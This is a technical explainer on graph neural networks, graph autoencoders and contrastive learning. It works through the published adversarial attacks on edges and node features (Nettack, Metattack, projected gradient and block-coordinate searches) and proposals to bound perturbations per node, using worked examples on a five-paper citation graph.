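# Adversarial robustness of graph neural networks and graph autoencoders to changed edges and node features

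## Graph neural networks, graph autoencoders and contrastive learning

A graph neural network is a machine learning model for graphs, which consist of nodes, such as papers, accounts or atoms, and the edges that join them. It computes a vector for each node, called the node's representation, from the attributes of the node and its neighbours. Because every prediction uses other nodes' data, someone who adds an edge or edits an attribute in one part of the graph can change predictions in another. Research on adversarial robustness measures how much such changes harm predictions and how much training can limit the harm.

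In a survey of pretrained graph models, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) date the rise of graph neural networks to 2016. Earlier methods such as DeepWalk learned a vector for each node from random walks along the edges and ignored the nodes' features. Since about 2023, researchers have also pretrained large models on many graphs at once.

### One layer, worked through

In an example citation graph of five papers, papers 1, 2 and 3 all cite one another, and edges also join paper 3 to paper 4 and paper 4 to paper 5. The first three papers are about neural networks and contain the word "neuron", while the last two are about number theory and contain the word "prime". The adjacency matrix A records the edges, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two papers. The node feature matrix X records the words, with one row per paper and one column per word.

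```
      0 1 1 0 0          1 0
      1 0 1 0 0          1 0
A  =  1 1 0 1 0     X =  1 0
      0 0 1 0 1          0 1
      0 0 0 1 0          0 1
```

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which is still the usual starting point. One layer of it follows the rule

H' = σ(Â H W).

H has one row per node and equals X in the first layer. Training sets the weight matrix W. Here σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Â is the adjacency matrix after two changes. First, each node gets an edge to itself (a self-loop), so that it keeps part of its own vector. Then each entry is divided by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the degrees of the two nodes (their numbers of edges, including self-loops). This stops nodes with many neighbours from dominating the others.

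In the example the degrees are 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2. Paper 3 therefore takes in papers 1, 2 and 4 with a weight of 1/√12 ≈ 0.2887 each and itself with a weight of 1/4. Its "neuron" entry becomes 0.2887 + 0.2887 + 0.25 = 0.827 and its "prime" entry 0.289. Suppose that W has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so that the first output is "neuron" minus "prime" and the second is the reverse. The layer then gives:

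| Paper | Features | After averaging (ÂX) | Output (H') |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.955, 0) | (0.955, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0.955, 0) | (0.955, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0.827, 0.289) | (0.539, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (0.289, 0.742) | (0, 0.453) |
| 5 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.908) | (0, 0.908) |

Papers 1 and 3 have identical features, yet paper 3 ends up with a much weaker "neuron" signal, because its one link to paper 4 mixes in the other topic. (The weights in a row of Â do not add up to exactly one, so "average" is a slightly loose word for what a GCN does.)

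This exchange between neighbours is called message passing. With a second layer, paper 4 would also influence papers 1 and 2, and in general k layers carry information between nodes up to k steps apart. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers. All nodes share the same W, and the order of a node's neighbours makes no difference. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) attributes both the strengths of graph networks and their characteristic failures to these two properties.

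### The citation graphs and homophily

To classify nodes, Kipf and Welling stacked two layers, turned the output into class probabilities and trained on the few nodes with known labels. They tested the model on three citation graphs that nearly all later work has reused. In these graphs, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations treated as undirected, the features record which words occur in each paper, and the classes are research topics.

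| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 140 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 | 120 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 60 |

Some papers give edge counts about twice as large, because common software stores each link once in each direction.

With 20 labels per class, the GCN classified 81.5% of Cora's test papers correctly. The same network without the edges, a multilayer perceptron that uses only each paper's own words, classified 55.1% correctly. On Citeseer the edges raised accuracy from 46.5% to 70.3%, and on PubMed from 71.4% to 79.0%. Label propagation, an older method that spreads the known labels along the edges without using the words, reached 68.0% on Cora.

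Edges help this much because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. This tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class is called homophily, and one simple measure of it is the share of edges that do so. In the five-paper graph, four of the five edges join papers of the same class, and the exception is the link between papers 3 and 4. Averaging over neighbours makes classes easier to tell apart when homophily is high and harder under heterophily, where edges mostly join different classes. Bahi lists heterophily among the weaknesses that recur in almost every field of application.

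Researchers normally use the three citation graphs in the transductive setting, where the test nodes, with their features and edges, are in the graph during training and only their labels are missing. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are added only after training. Two common inductive benchmarks are a graph of Reddit posts, with test posts from later days of the month, and PPI, a set of protein interaction graphs from different human tissues, with whole graphs held out of training.

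### Graph autoencoders

A GCN classifier needs labels. An autoencoder does without them: an encoder turns the input into a code, a decoder rebuilds the input from the code, and training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, applied this to graphs. Their encoder is a two-layer GCN that computes a code zᵢ for each node from A and X. Their decoder has nothing to learn. It takes the inner product of two codes and converts it into the probability of an edge,

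pᵢⱼ = σ(zᵢ · zⱼ),

where σ is now the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Codes that point the same way give a probability near one. The reconstruction loss compares these probabilities with A:

L = −Σᵢⱼ [ w Aᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + (1 − Aᵢⱼ) log(1 − pᵢⱼ) ].

The factor w gives existing edges extra weight, which is necessary when a graph is sparse. Cora has about 3.67 million pairs of nodes, and an edge joins only one pair in 675. With w = 1, a model could get a low loss by predicting that almost no pairs are connected.

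The outputs in the table above can stand in for codes. Papers 1 and 2 have an inner product of 0.913 and so an edge probability of 0.71. Papers 3 and 4 have an inner product of zero and a probability of 0.50, the same as papers 1 and 5, which no edge joins. To lower the loss, training has to turn the codes of 3 and 4 towards each other in spite of their different topics, and a false edge would exert exactly the same pull. (With these codes no probability can fall below 0.5, since ReLU has removed all negative numbers. Kipf and Welling leave ReLU off the last layer, so that codes can also point in opposite directions.)

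The variational version encodes each node as a distribution instead of a single code. The encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a spread sᵢ, and *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks on Link Prediction* (2021) gives the sampling step as zᵢ = μᵢ + sᵢε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution. The loss gains a second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises distributions far from the standard normal. The decoder therefore has to work from noisy codes that stay close to zero. Kipf and Welling acknowledged that this may poorly suit the inner-product decoder, which tends to push codes away from zero.

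### Judging a representation

Link prediction is the natural test for a model that rebuilds edges. Kipf and Welling removed 10% of the citation links for testing and 5% for tuning, trained on the rest, and checked whether the model scored the removed links above an equal number of unconnected pairs. Their main measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random true edge scores higher than a random non-edge, so guessing gives 50%. On Cora the plain autoencoder reached 91.0% and the variational one 91.4%. On PubMed the plain version scored higher, with 96.4% to the variational version's 94.4%. Most of the benefit came from the node features, since without them both versions scored about 84% on Cora, no better than spectral clustering, a much older technique.

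A second test is classification. The researcher freezes the encoder, trains a linear classifier on the codes of the labelled nodes and measures its accuracy on the test nodes. The classifier is deliberately simple, so it can succeed only if the encoder has already separated the classes. To test clustering, the researcher uses the k-means algorithm to sort the codes into as many groups as there are classes, then compares the groups with the true classes using a score such as normalised mutual information (1 for a perfect match).

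A representation can do well on one test and badly on another. *GraphMAE* (Hou, Dong and colleagues, 2022) includes a comparison in which the plain graph autoencoder gets 71.5% on Cora classification, ten points below the supervised GCN.

### Masked feature reconstruction

Hou and colleagues attributed this gap largely to what the autoencoders are trained to reconstruct. Reconstructing edges favors codes that record which nodes are connected, which is what link prediction needs, while classification depends more on the node features. But when a model is trained to reconstruct features, it can copy the input without learning anything if the code is large enough to hold the whole input.

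GraphMAE avoids this problem by hiding the features it has to reconstruct. During training, it replaces the features of a random subset of nodes, often about half, with the same learned placeholder vector. The encoder processes this masked X together with the unchanged A. Before decoding, in a step the paper calls re-masking, a second placeholder replaces the codes of the masked nodes. The decoder is a one-layer graph network, so it can reconstruct a masked node's features only from the codes of its neighbors. After training, the model uses only the encoder, which runs on the unmasked graph.

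The loss is the scaled cosine error. For a hidden node with true features xᵢ and reconstruction zᵢ it is

(1 − cos(xᵢ, zᵢ))^γ, with γ ≥ 1,

averaged over the hidden nodes. The cosine depends only on a vector's direction, so nodes with large feature values cannot dominate, as they can with the squared error that earlier models used. The exponent shifts attention to the hard cases. A node with error 0.8 counts eight times as much as a node with error 0.1 when γ = 1, and 64 times as much when γ = 2.

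GraphMAE reached 84.2% on Cora with a linear classifier, above the supervised GCN. The loss function and the masking account for most of the gain. Replacing the cosine loss with squared error lowered accuracy to 79.1% on Cora and from 81.1% to 73.1% on PubMed. Accuracy on Cora was 79.7% without masking and 82.7% without re-masking. It also fell on Cora once the model hid more than half the nodes, while on PubMed it held up with 70% to 90% hidden. Hou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because when neighbours closely resemble each other, a few are enough to fill in a missing one. This makes it fairly clear that the method depends on homophily and on correct edges.

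Other masked autoencoders hide edges instead. *A Survey on Masked Autoencoder for Self-supervised Learning in Vision and Beyond* (2022) identifies MGAE as the first masked autoencoder for graphs. It hides random edges, encodes the remaining graph and predicts the missing edges. MaskGAE, a similar but later model, also predicts each node's degree. In *Generative and Contrastive Graph Representation Learning*, Chen and Mukherjee (2025) compared MaskGAE with GraphMAE on link prediction. MaskGAE scored an AUC of 96.5% on Cora, against 88.8% for GraphMAE, and 98.0% against 74.0% on a graph of computer products from Amazon.

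### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an encoder without reconstructing the input. The encoder learns to give similar representations to items that belong together (positives) and dissimilar ones to items that do not (negatives). Methods differ mainly in how they choose these pairs.

Veličković, Fedus and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Graph Infomax*, paired nodes with a summary of the whole graph. Their method, DGI, computes this summary by averaging all node representations into one vector. It then shuffles the rows of X while leaving A unchanged, so that every paper's words move to another paper's position, and encodes this scrambled graph as well. A small scoring function learns to distinguish real nodes paired with the summary from scrambled nodes paired with it. To help it succeed, the encoder has to capture how features and positions fit together in the real graph.

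On Cora, DGI reached 82.3% accuracy. Veličković and colleagues also reported that a linear classifier got 47.9% on the raw words and 69.3% on the output of a GCN encoder with random weights. More than half of DGI's improvement over raw features therefore came from averaging over neighbours with an untrained encoder.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Graph Contrastive Representation Learning*, compared nodes with nodes. At each training step their method, GRACE, makes two damaged copies, or views, of the graph. In each it deletes edges at random and sets randomly chosen columns of X to zero. On Cora one view lost about 20% of its edges and 30% of its feature columns, and the other 40% of each. The shared encoder gives node i the representation uᵢ in one view and vᵢ in the other. These two are the positive pair, and every other node in either view is a negative. The loss for node i is

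ℓᵢ = −log [ e^(s(uᵢ,vᵢ)/τ) / ( e^(s(uᵢ,vᵢ)/τ) + Σₖ≠ᵢ e^(s(uᵢ,vₖ)/τ) + Σₖ≠ᵢ e^(s(uᵢ,uₖ)/τ) ) ],

where s is the cosine similarity after a small extra network has transformed both vectors, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The full loss averages this over all nodes, with each view taking its turn as the starting point.

Suppose that a node has a positive at similarity 0.9 and two negatives at 0.1, with τ = 0.5. The fraction is 6.05/8.49 and the loss is 0.34. If the similarity of both negatives rises to 0.8, the loss rises to 0.97, although the positive pair has not changed. On Cora each node has 5,414 negatives. Many of them are papers on the same topic, and training pushes them away like the others because the loss does not use labels.

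GRACE scored 83.3% on Cora using random splits in which the classifier trained on 10% of all nodes, about 270 papers. Hou and colleagues list it at 81.9% on the standard split, which has 140 labels. In tests on Citeseer, removing feature masking lowered GRACE's accuracy by about two points, while removing edge deletion made almost no difference. Accuracy stayed fairly steady until the views lost more than about half of their edges and features, but these losses were random, which makes them easier to withstand than changes chosen by an attacker.

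### Combining reconstruction and contrast

*CORE* (Bo and Fang, 2025) combines masked autoencoding with contrastive learning by keeping GraphMAE's masking and replacing its cosine error with a contrastive loss. Each positive pair consists of a hidden node's reconstruction and its true features, and the negatives are the reconstructions of other hidden nodes. The encoder receives the same placeholder for every hidden node, so the model can distinguish these nodes only by their surroundings.

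Bo and Fang also argue that masked reconstruction is a special case of contrastive learning, reached when the temperature goes to zero and the model rebuilds unmasked nodes perfectly. They present these conditions as idealised, and one step of the argument is loose. Once the negatives drop out in the limit, the contrastive loss is zero whatever the similarity of the positive pair, so the limit alone gives no reason to raise that similarity. The gains on the citation graphs are small. Adding the new loss to GraphMAE raised its score from 83.7% to 84.1% on Cora and from 72.9% to 74.0% on Citeseer, and left it at 80.6% on PubMed, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points. The score on PPI rose by two points.

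Chen and Mukherjee added up four losses: masked feature reconstruction, edge reconstruction, a contrast between nodes, and a contrast between views of the whole graph. For the node contrast they ran the Louvain algorithm, which finds densely linked communities, and took nodes from the same community as positives. They then built the model up one part at a time and applied all three tests:

| Cora | Masked features only | With node contrast | With both contrasts | With edge reconstruction too |
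|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy (%) | 87.80 | 87.80 | 87.82 | 87.78 |
| Link prediction AUC (%) | 84.8 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 98.5 |
| Clustering (mutual information) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Classification did not change, while link prediction rose by almost 14 points, mostly because of the node contrast. (The accuracies follow a different protocol from GraphMAE's 84.2% and cannot be compared with it.) On a graph of Amazon photo products, most of the gain in link prediction came from edge reconstruction. Link prediction rose from 50%, which is chance, to only 62% with both contrasts, then to 99% with edge reconstruction. Classification also improved, from 89.6% to 93.6%.

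Chen and Mukherjee also found that the published code of GCMAE, an earlier model of this mixed kind, used the test edges during training for link prediction. They fixed this error and a faulty loss function before including GCMAE in their comparison.

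## What counts as an adversarial perturbation of a graph

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a graph that an attacker picks because it makes a model's predictions worse. Unlike an ordinary data error, it comes from a search for the most harmful change available. A budget limits how much the attacker may change, since otherwise the attacker could replace the whole graph.

The five-paper graph is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose that someone wants the one-layer GCN to mistake paper 3, which is about neural networks, for number theory, and can change edges but not words. The attacker can add or delete an edge between any of the ten pairs of papers. The GCN classifies paper 3 correctly as long as its "neuron" signal is larger than its "prime" signal:

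| Change | "Neuron" | "Prime" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | 0.289 | 0.539 |
| Delete the edge between 1 and 3 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Add an edge between 3 and 5 | 0.716 | 0.516 | 0.200 |
| Both | 0.539 | 0.577 | −0.039 |

The false edge between papers 3 and 5 is the most harmful single change, but the attacker needs two changes to succeed.

### The evasion and poisoning problems

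An evasion attack changes the graph after training, so the model's weights θ stay fixed. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, treat the attack on edges as a maximisation problem, essentially

max L(f_θ(A′, X)) over all A′ with ‖A′ − A‖₀ ≤ Δ.

Here f_θ is the trained model, L is a loss that rises as the predictions get worse, A′ is the changed adjacency matrix and Δ is the budget. The expression ‖A′ − A‖₀ counts the entries where the two matrices differ. Changing an undirected edge changes two entries, so the same Δ allows twice as many edge changes if a paper counts each edge once instead of twice.

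A poisoning attack changes the graph before training. The weights then depend on the attacker's changes, and the problem becomes

max L(f_θ*(A′, X)) over all permitted A′, where θ* = argmin_θ L_train(f_θ(A′, X)).

A poisoning attack is one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the weights with the lowest training loss on a given graph. The outer problem is to find the graph on which ordinary training gives the worst model. To score one candidate graph exactly, the attacker would have to train a model on it, and on Cora a budget of two edge changes already allows about 6.7 trillion candidates.

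In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) showed how much of the damage can come from the inner problem, training the model. Their poisoning attack changed 25% of the edges of Cora-ML, a citation graph similar to Cora with 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges. A model trained on the clean graph classified 85% of the papers correctly on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. A model trained on the poisoned graph classified only about half of the papers correctly, even on the clean graph.

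The same paper compares chosen changes with mostly random ones. A GCN trained on the clean Cora-ML graph misclassified 16.6% of the unlabelled papers. Changing 5% of the edges with DICE, a simple method that deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between classes, raised the error to 18.0%. The same number of changes made by the paper's own attack, usually known as Metattack, raised it to 24.5%, even though only DICE had access to the true labels of all nodes. Joining different classes is therefore only part of what makes an edge harmful, and Zügner and Günnemann left the rest unexplained.

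### Changes, targets and knowledge

An attacker may change edges, node features or both, and an attack on both is a dual attack. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, set a joint budget for graphs whose features are all 0 or 1:

Σᵤᵢ |Xᵤᵢ − X′ᵤᵢ| + Σᵤ<ᵥ |Aᵤᵥ − A′ᵤᵥ| ≤ Δ.

One changed word counts the same toward the budget as one changed edge. This is only a convention, since a false citation may be much harder to add than a word. If the features are real numbers, the budget also has to limit the size of each change, because otherwise an enormous change would count the same as a tiny one.

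A local attack targets one node, while a global attack is meant to lower accuracy across the whole test set with one shared budget. Zügner and colleagues also distinguish the target from the nodes the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the attacker changes the target's own edges or features. In an influencer attack, the attacker changes only other nodes, for example by hijacking some accounts to change how the model classifies another.

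A local attack can succeed with very few changes. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that made one change for each of 50 Cora papers that a GCN had classified correctly. As an evasion attack, Nettack (Zügner and colleagues) made the GCN misclassify 29.6% of these papers, averaged over repeated runs. The figure was 33.5% when the GCN was retrained on the changed graph.

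Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and the labels. A gray-box attacker knows the training data and labels but not the model, so it trains a substitute, called a surrogate, and attacks that. Applying the resulting perturbation to the real model is called a transfer attack. A black-box attacker knows neither the weights nor the labels, and may see only the model's outputs.

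Geisler and colleagues study white-box attacks because a defender needs to know the worst case. If the model has a defence, finding the worst case also requires an adaptive attack, which is designed against that defence. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) concludes that evaluations of defences against edge changes have been too optimistic. An attacker with less knowledge can still do damage. Zügner and Günnemann ran Metattack on a part of Cora-ML containing only 30% of its nodes and copied the changes into the full graph. After changes to 10% of the edges, the GCN's error was 21.2%, compared with 16.6% on the clean graph.

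### Nettack: greedy search on a linear model

Nettack is a local attack on edges and features. It avoids the inner training problem by working on a surrogate with fixed weights. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU step between the layers, so that the two weight matrices merge into one:

Z = softmax(Â²XW).

The attacker trains this model once on the clean graph. For the target node, Nettack then computes the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the original class, and tries to make this difference as large as possible. The search has four steps:

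1. List all edge and feature changes that the constraints permit.
2. Compute the difference in scores that each change would produce.
3. Make the single change with the best result.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Finally, the victim trains the real model on the changed graph. Because the surrogate is linear, Nettack can update each affected entry of Â² in constant time after an edge change, without multiplying the matrices again. A formula gives the best feature change directly.

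A greedy search takes the best next step without looking further ahead. This works in the five-paper graph, where the best first change is the edge between papers 3 and 5 and the best second change completes the attack. But a greedy search can miss two changes that are harmful only together.

Nettack's constraints are meant to keep its changes unnoticeable. One is a statistical test that rejects any edge change that would make the distribution of node degrees look different from the original. The other allows Nettack to add a word to a paper only if that word appears often enough elsewhere alongside words already in the paper. For papers on neural networks, the altered words included "probabilistic" and "bayesian" with the second constraint, and "david" and "efforts" without it.

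### Metattack: gradients through training

Metattack is a global poisoning attack, and it deals with the inner problem directly. Zügner and Günnemann treat the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training procedure, much like the learning rate. Training by gradient descent repeats the step

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L_train(f_θₜ(A, X)),

where α is the learning rate. Every step uses A, so the final weights depend on A through the whole chain of steps. Metattack trains a linear surrogate for 100 steps and then applies the chain rule backwards through all of them. The result is the meta-gradient, which estimates how much the loss *after training* would change if a given entry of A changed slightly.

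For two unconnected nodes, a positive meta-gradient means that adding an edge should raise the loss. Deleting an edge lowers Aᵤᵥ, so the sign has to be reversed for connected nodes. Metattack therefore scores each pair by multiplying its meta-gradient by 1 − 2Aᵤᵥ. It flips the permitted pair with the highest score, retrains the surrogate from new random weights, and repeats until it has used up the budget.

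The attacker wants to raise the loss on the test nodes but does not have their labels. Metattack uses self-training, in which a first model predicts the missing labels and the attack maximises the loss against those predictions. This version produced the 24.5% error on Cora-ML, while a version that used only the known training labels produced 22.0%.

The attack is much weaker if it does not go back through training. Zügner and Günnemann also tested a first-order version, which trains the surrogate but then treats its weights as independent of the graph. It raised the error only from 16.6% to 17.2%. The full method needs a lot of memory because it stores the whole course of training, although some approximations that need less memory achieved more than half of its effect.

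About 80% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML added edges, mostly between papers of different classes. On Citeseer, changing 5% of the edges made the GCN less accurate than a classifier that ignored the edges.

### Projected gradient descent: fractional edges

Nettack and Metattack make one change at a time. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead adjust all possible changes together. Each pair of nodes gets a number s between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping that pair. During the search, an absent edge with s = 0.3 acts as an edge of weight 0.3, and an existing edge with s = 0.3 keeps a weight of 0.7. The loss then varies smoothly with s, so the attacker can follow its gradient.

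After each gradient step, the numbers may add up to more than the budget. A projection returns them to the nearest permitted values by subtracting the same amount from every number and clipping the results to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose three pairs have the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the budget is one change. Subtracting 1/3 from each gives 0.567, 0.367 and 0.067, which add up to one.

The attacker needs a real graph, so Xu and colleagues use these probabilities to draw several random sets of changes, discard any set that exceeds the budget and keep the most harmful one left. Converting to whole edges can weaken the attack, since a graph with fractional edges may harm the model's predictions more than any nearby real graph. For poisoning, they alternate between training the weights and adjusting the changes.

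*Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes such gradient-based searches as much better than the classical greedy method. But when Geisler and colleagues compared attacks on Cora-ML with a budget of 10% of the edges, projected gradient descent lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2%, while a greedy gradient attack lowered it to 64.1%. The greedy attack used a loss function designed for it, so the choice of loss may matter as much as the choice of search.

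### PR-BCD: the same search on random blocks

Projected gradient descent needs a number for every pair of nodes. PubMed, with fewer than 20,000 nodes, has about 194 million pairs, and Geisler and colleagues put the memory for an attack on the full matrix at around 20 GB. Their method, projected randomized block coordinate descent or PR-BCD, considers only a random selection of pairs at any time:

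1. Draw a block of random node pairs and set their probabilities to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on the pairs in the block.
3. Project the probabilities back onto the budget.
4. Keep the promising pairs and replace those at zero with new random ones. If more than half of the block is above zero, keep only the top half.
5. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the remaining ones.
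6. Draw a graph from the final probabilities.

The projection keeps the *expected* number of changes within the budget. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), which also adapts PR-BCD to poisoning, describes the last step as drawing several graphs and returning the one that works best.

Beyond the memory that the model itself needs, PR-BCD's memory use depends on the size of the block. The attack seems to lose little strength, since it lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 64.5%. Geisler and colleagues also ran it on a graph of 2.4 million products, for which the full matrix would take 24 terabytes. Changing about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a model that ignores the edges.

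Geisler and colleagues also found that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is a poor objective for global attacks. If a node is already misclassified and the probability of its true class falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss rises by 2.3, but the number of errors stays the same. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 in a two-class problem changes the prediction but raises the loss by only 0.2. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore uses much of its budget on nodes that are already misclassified. They replaced cross-entropy with the hyperbolic tangent of the gap between the best wrong score and the correct score. This function is steepest near a gap of zero and levels off on both sides, so the search concentrates on nodes close to the decision boundary.

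None of these methods is certain to find the worst graph, so the accuracy that remains after an attack is an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy. A better search may lower accuracy further, and only a certificate gives a lower limit on the worst case.

### Attacks without labels

An attacker can work without labels, as graph autoencoders and contrastive encoders do. The evasion and poisoning formulas still apply when L is a loss that does not use labels.

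With a reconstruction loss, the attacker can run the encoder on the changed graph and compare the decoder's output with the original edges. In the five-paper graph, if the GCN's outputs again stand in for codes, the decoder originally gives the true edge between papers 1 and 3 a probability of 0.63. After the two changes, the codes of these papers have an inner product of zero, so the probability falls to 0.50. With w = 1, the loss on that edge rises from 0.47 to 0.69. The comparison has to use the original A, because otherwise the loss would also rise when the model failed to reproduce the false edges.

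With a contrastive loss such as GRACE's, the attacker can use the clean graph as one view and the changed graph as the other. Raising the loss pushes each node's representation away from its clean version and towards those of other nodes. In the earlier example with one positive and two negatives, lowering the positive similarity from 0.9 to 0.3 without changing the negative similarities raises the loss from 0.34 to 0.85.

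In 2018, Bojchevski and Günnemann used the poisoning version of this idea in an attack that maximises DeepWalk's own loss after training. Attacks made with labels can also work on models trained without them, though not reliably. With 5% of the edges changed, Metattack raised the error of a classifier using DeepWalk's representations from 20.3% to 28.1% on Cora-ML, but left it almost unchanged on Citeseer.

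An even simpler aim is to move the representations as far as possible. *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) does this by adding new nodes to the graph at test time. The attack maximises ‖Z′ − Z‖², the sum of squared differences between the original nodes' representations before the attack (Z) and after it (Z′). For a linear two-layer model and new nodes with all-zero features, Kohli and Sikdar prove that the best edge weights follow the main eigenvector of a matrix computed from the node features and the model's weights. A black-box attacker can approximate these edge weights from the model's outputs, with one query and no training.

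A node's prediction can stay correct even when its representation shifts a lot, for example if the node moves further into the region of its own class. Label-free attacks are therefore an indirect way to lower accuracy, but they can harm several tasks that rely on the same representations.

### When a change alters the right answer

The definition so far assumes that the right answer stays the same when the graph changes. A person can check this for an image by looking at it, but a graph with thousands of nodes has no such easy check.

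Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that common budgets are too generous for this assumption. They say that a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 798 changes, although the average degree is only 5.68. The figure of 798 appears to be double the correct one. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, and 5% of that is 399, while 798 comes from counting each edge in both directions. The average degree of 5.68 (2 × 7,981 / 2,810) is consistent with 7,981 edges counted once.

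The correction halves the number, but the argument still holds. Replacing both neighbours of a paper that has only two takes four changes (two edges removed and two false ones added), so 399 changes can replace the whole neighbourhood of about 100 such papers. In their own experiments, Gosch and colleagues set the budget relative to the edges of the test nodes. With a tenth of Cora-ML's nodes in the test set, a 5% budget is roughly 40 edges. Gosch and colleagues also found that many successfully attacked nodes had received more changes than they originally had neighbours.

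Nettack's test of the degree distribution does not prevent this. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker can rewire the entire graph without changing any node's degree by repeatedly taking two edges and swapping their endpoints.

They propose a stricter definition, which uses a reference classifier g to stand for the right answer. A changed graph is adversarial for a model f at some node only if three conditions hold:

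- f and g agree on the clean graph.
- g gives the same answer on the changed graph.
- f gives a different answer on the changed graph.

If g's output changes and f's does not, the model is *over-robust*, meaning it still predicts a class that the graph no longer supports. A model that always predicts the same class is perfectly robust in the usual sense but over-robust by this definition.

Nobody has a perfect g for real graphs, so Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs with two classes, in which the probability of an edge depends only on whether two nodes share a class. Because they knew how the graphs were generated, they could calculate each node's most likely class and use that as g.

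In a version fitted to Cora, an edge joins two nodes of the same class with probability 0.63% and two nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%. Each neighbour therefore multiplies the odds of its own class by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. Missing edges have almost no effect when the classes are equally large. With the settings that Gosch and colleagues used, features typical of a class multiply the odds of that class by about three, which is less than one neighbour does.

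If a node with such features has three neighbours, all of its own class, its edges give odds of 4.2³, or about 74 to 1, in favour of that class. Its features raise the odds to about 228 to 1. Adding a false edge to the other class or deleting a true edge divides the odds by 4.2. After three such changes, the edges favour neither class, and the features leave odds of about 3 to 1 for the original class. A fourth change, one more than the node's original degree, makes the other class more likely, so the right answer changes.

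The attack on paper 3 fails this test. Before the attack, the paper had two neighbours from its own class and one from the other, and the odds under the same model were about 13 to 1 for neural networks. After the two changes, it has one neighbour from its own class and two from the other, and the odds are 0.73 to 1, so the GCN's changed prediction is not a mistake by the stricter definition.

Gosch and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. For most nodes in the artificial graphs, the usual budgets included many changed graphs in which the node's correct class was different. Every graph neural network they tested was over-robust, and a considerable part of the networks' robustness, as usually measured, was over-robustness. They saw similar patterns on real graphs, but that evidence is weaker because the reference classifier has to be guessed.

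### Limits for each node

The adversarial training paper by Gosch and colleagues offers a practical remedy called locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent (LR-BCD). It keeps PR-BCD's budget Δ for the whole graph and adds a budget for each node, which they normally set to half the node's degree, rounded down.

Only the projection step has to change. LR-BCD goes through the proposed changes from largest to smallest value and accepts each one that fits within what remains of the overall budget and the budgets of both nodes. If a change doesn't fit, LR-BCD reduces or drops it. This greedy rule replaces an exact projection, which would be very hard to compute with so many separate limits.

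In the five-paper graph, paper 3 has three neighbours and a limit of one change. Paper 5 has one neighbour and a limit of zero, so the attacker cannot add the false edge between them. The attacker can still delete the edge between papers 1 and 3, but the GCN then classifies paper 3 correctly.

The local limit matters most when the overall budget is large. Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with both methods, in the inductive setting:

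| Overall budget | PR-BCD accuracy (%) | LR-BCD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| 10% | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| 25% | 38.0 | 48.5 |

Ten points of the damage at the larger budget depended on changing some nodes by more than half their degree. Most of the damage remained under the stricter rule, so unreasonable budgets only partly explain the GCN's weakness.

Limiting changes to half a node's degree is still a rule of thumb. It treats all neighbours alike, although fewer changes are enough to alter the right answer for a node with mixed neighbours. If three of a node's five neighbours share its class, the limit allows two changes, which in the artificial model can turn odds of 13 to 1 in favour of its class into odds against it. Gosch and colleagues used a quarter of the degree for arXiv, a larger citation graph, and acknowledge that the right set of permitted changes is "application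 specific".

One reason is that attackers can make different changes in different systems. Kohli and Sikdar consider it unrealistic that an attacker could edit existing links in a social network, but quite realistic that someone could create fake accounts and connect them to real users. A limit based on a node's original degree is of little use for a new account, which has none.

Another reason is that edges relate to the right answer in different ways. If the task is to find communities in a social network, a person who drops all old contacts and gains new ones may really have moved to another community. But a paper on neural networks keeps its topic however many false citations someone adds. The artificial model gives the most likely class given the graph, which can differ from the true class. If a paper's text clearly identifies its topic, a reference classifier that uses the text would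 give the same answer after any edge change, so even a complete rewiring would be a fair test.

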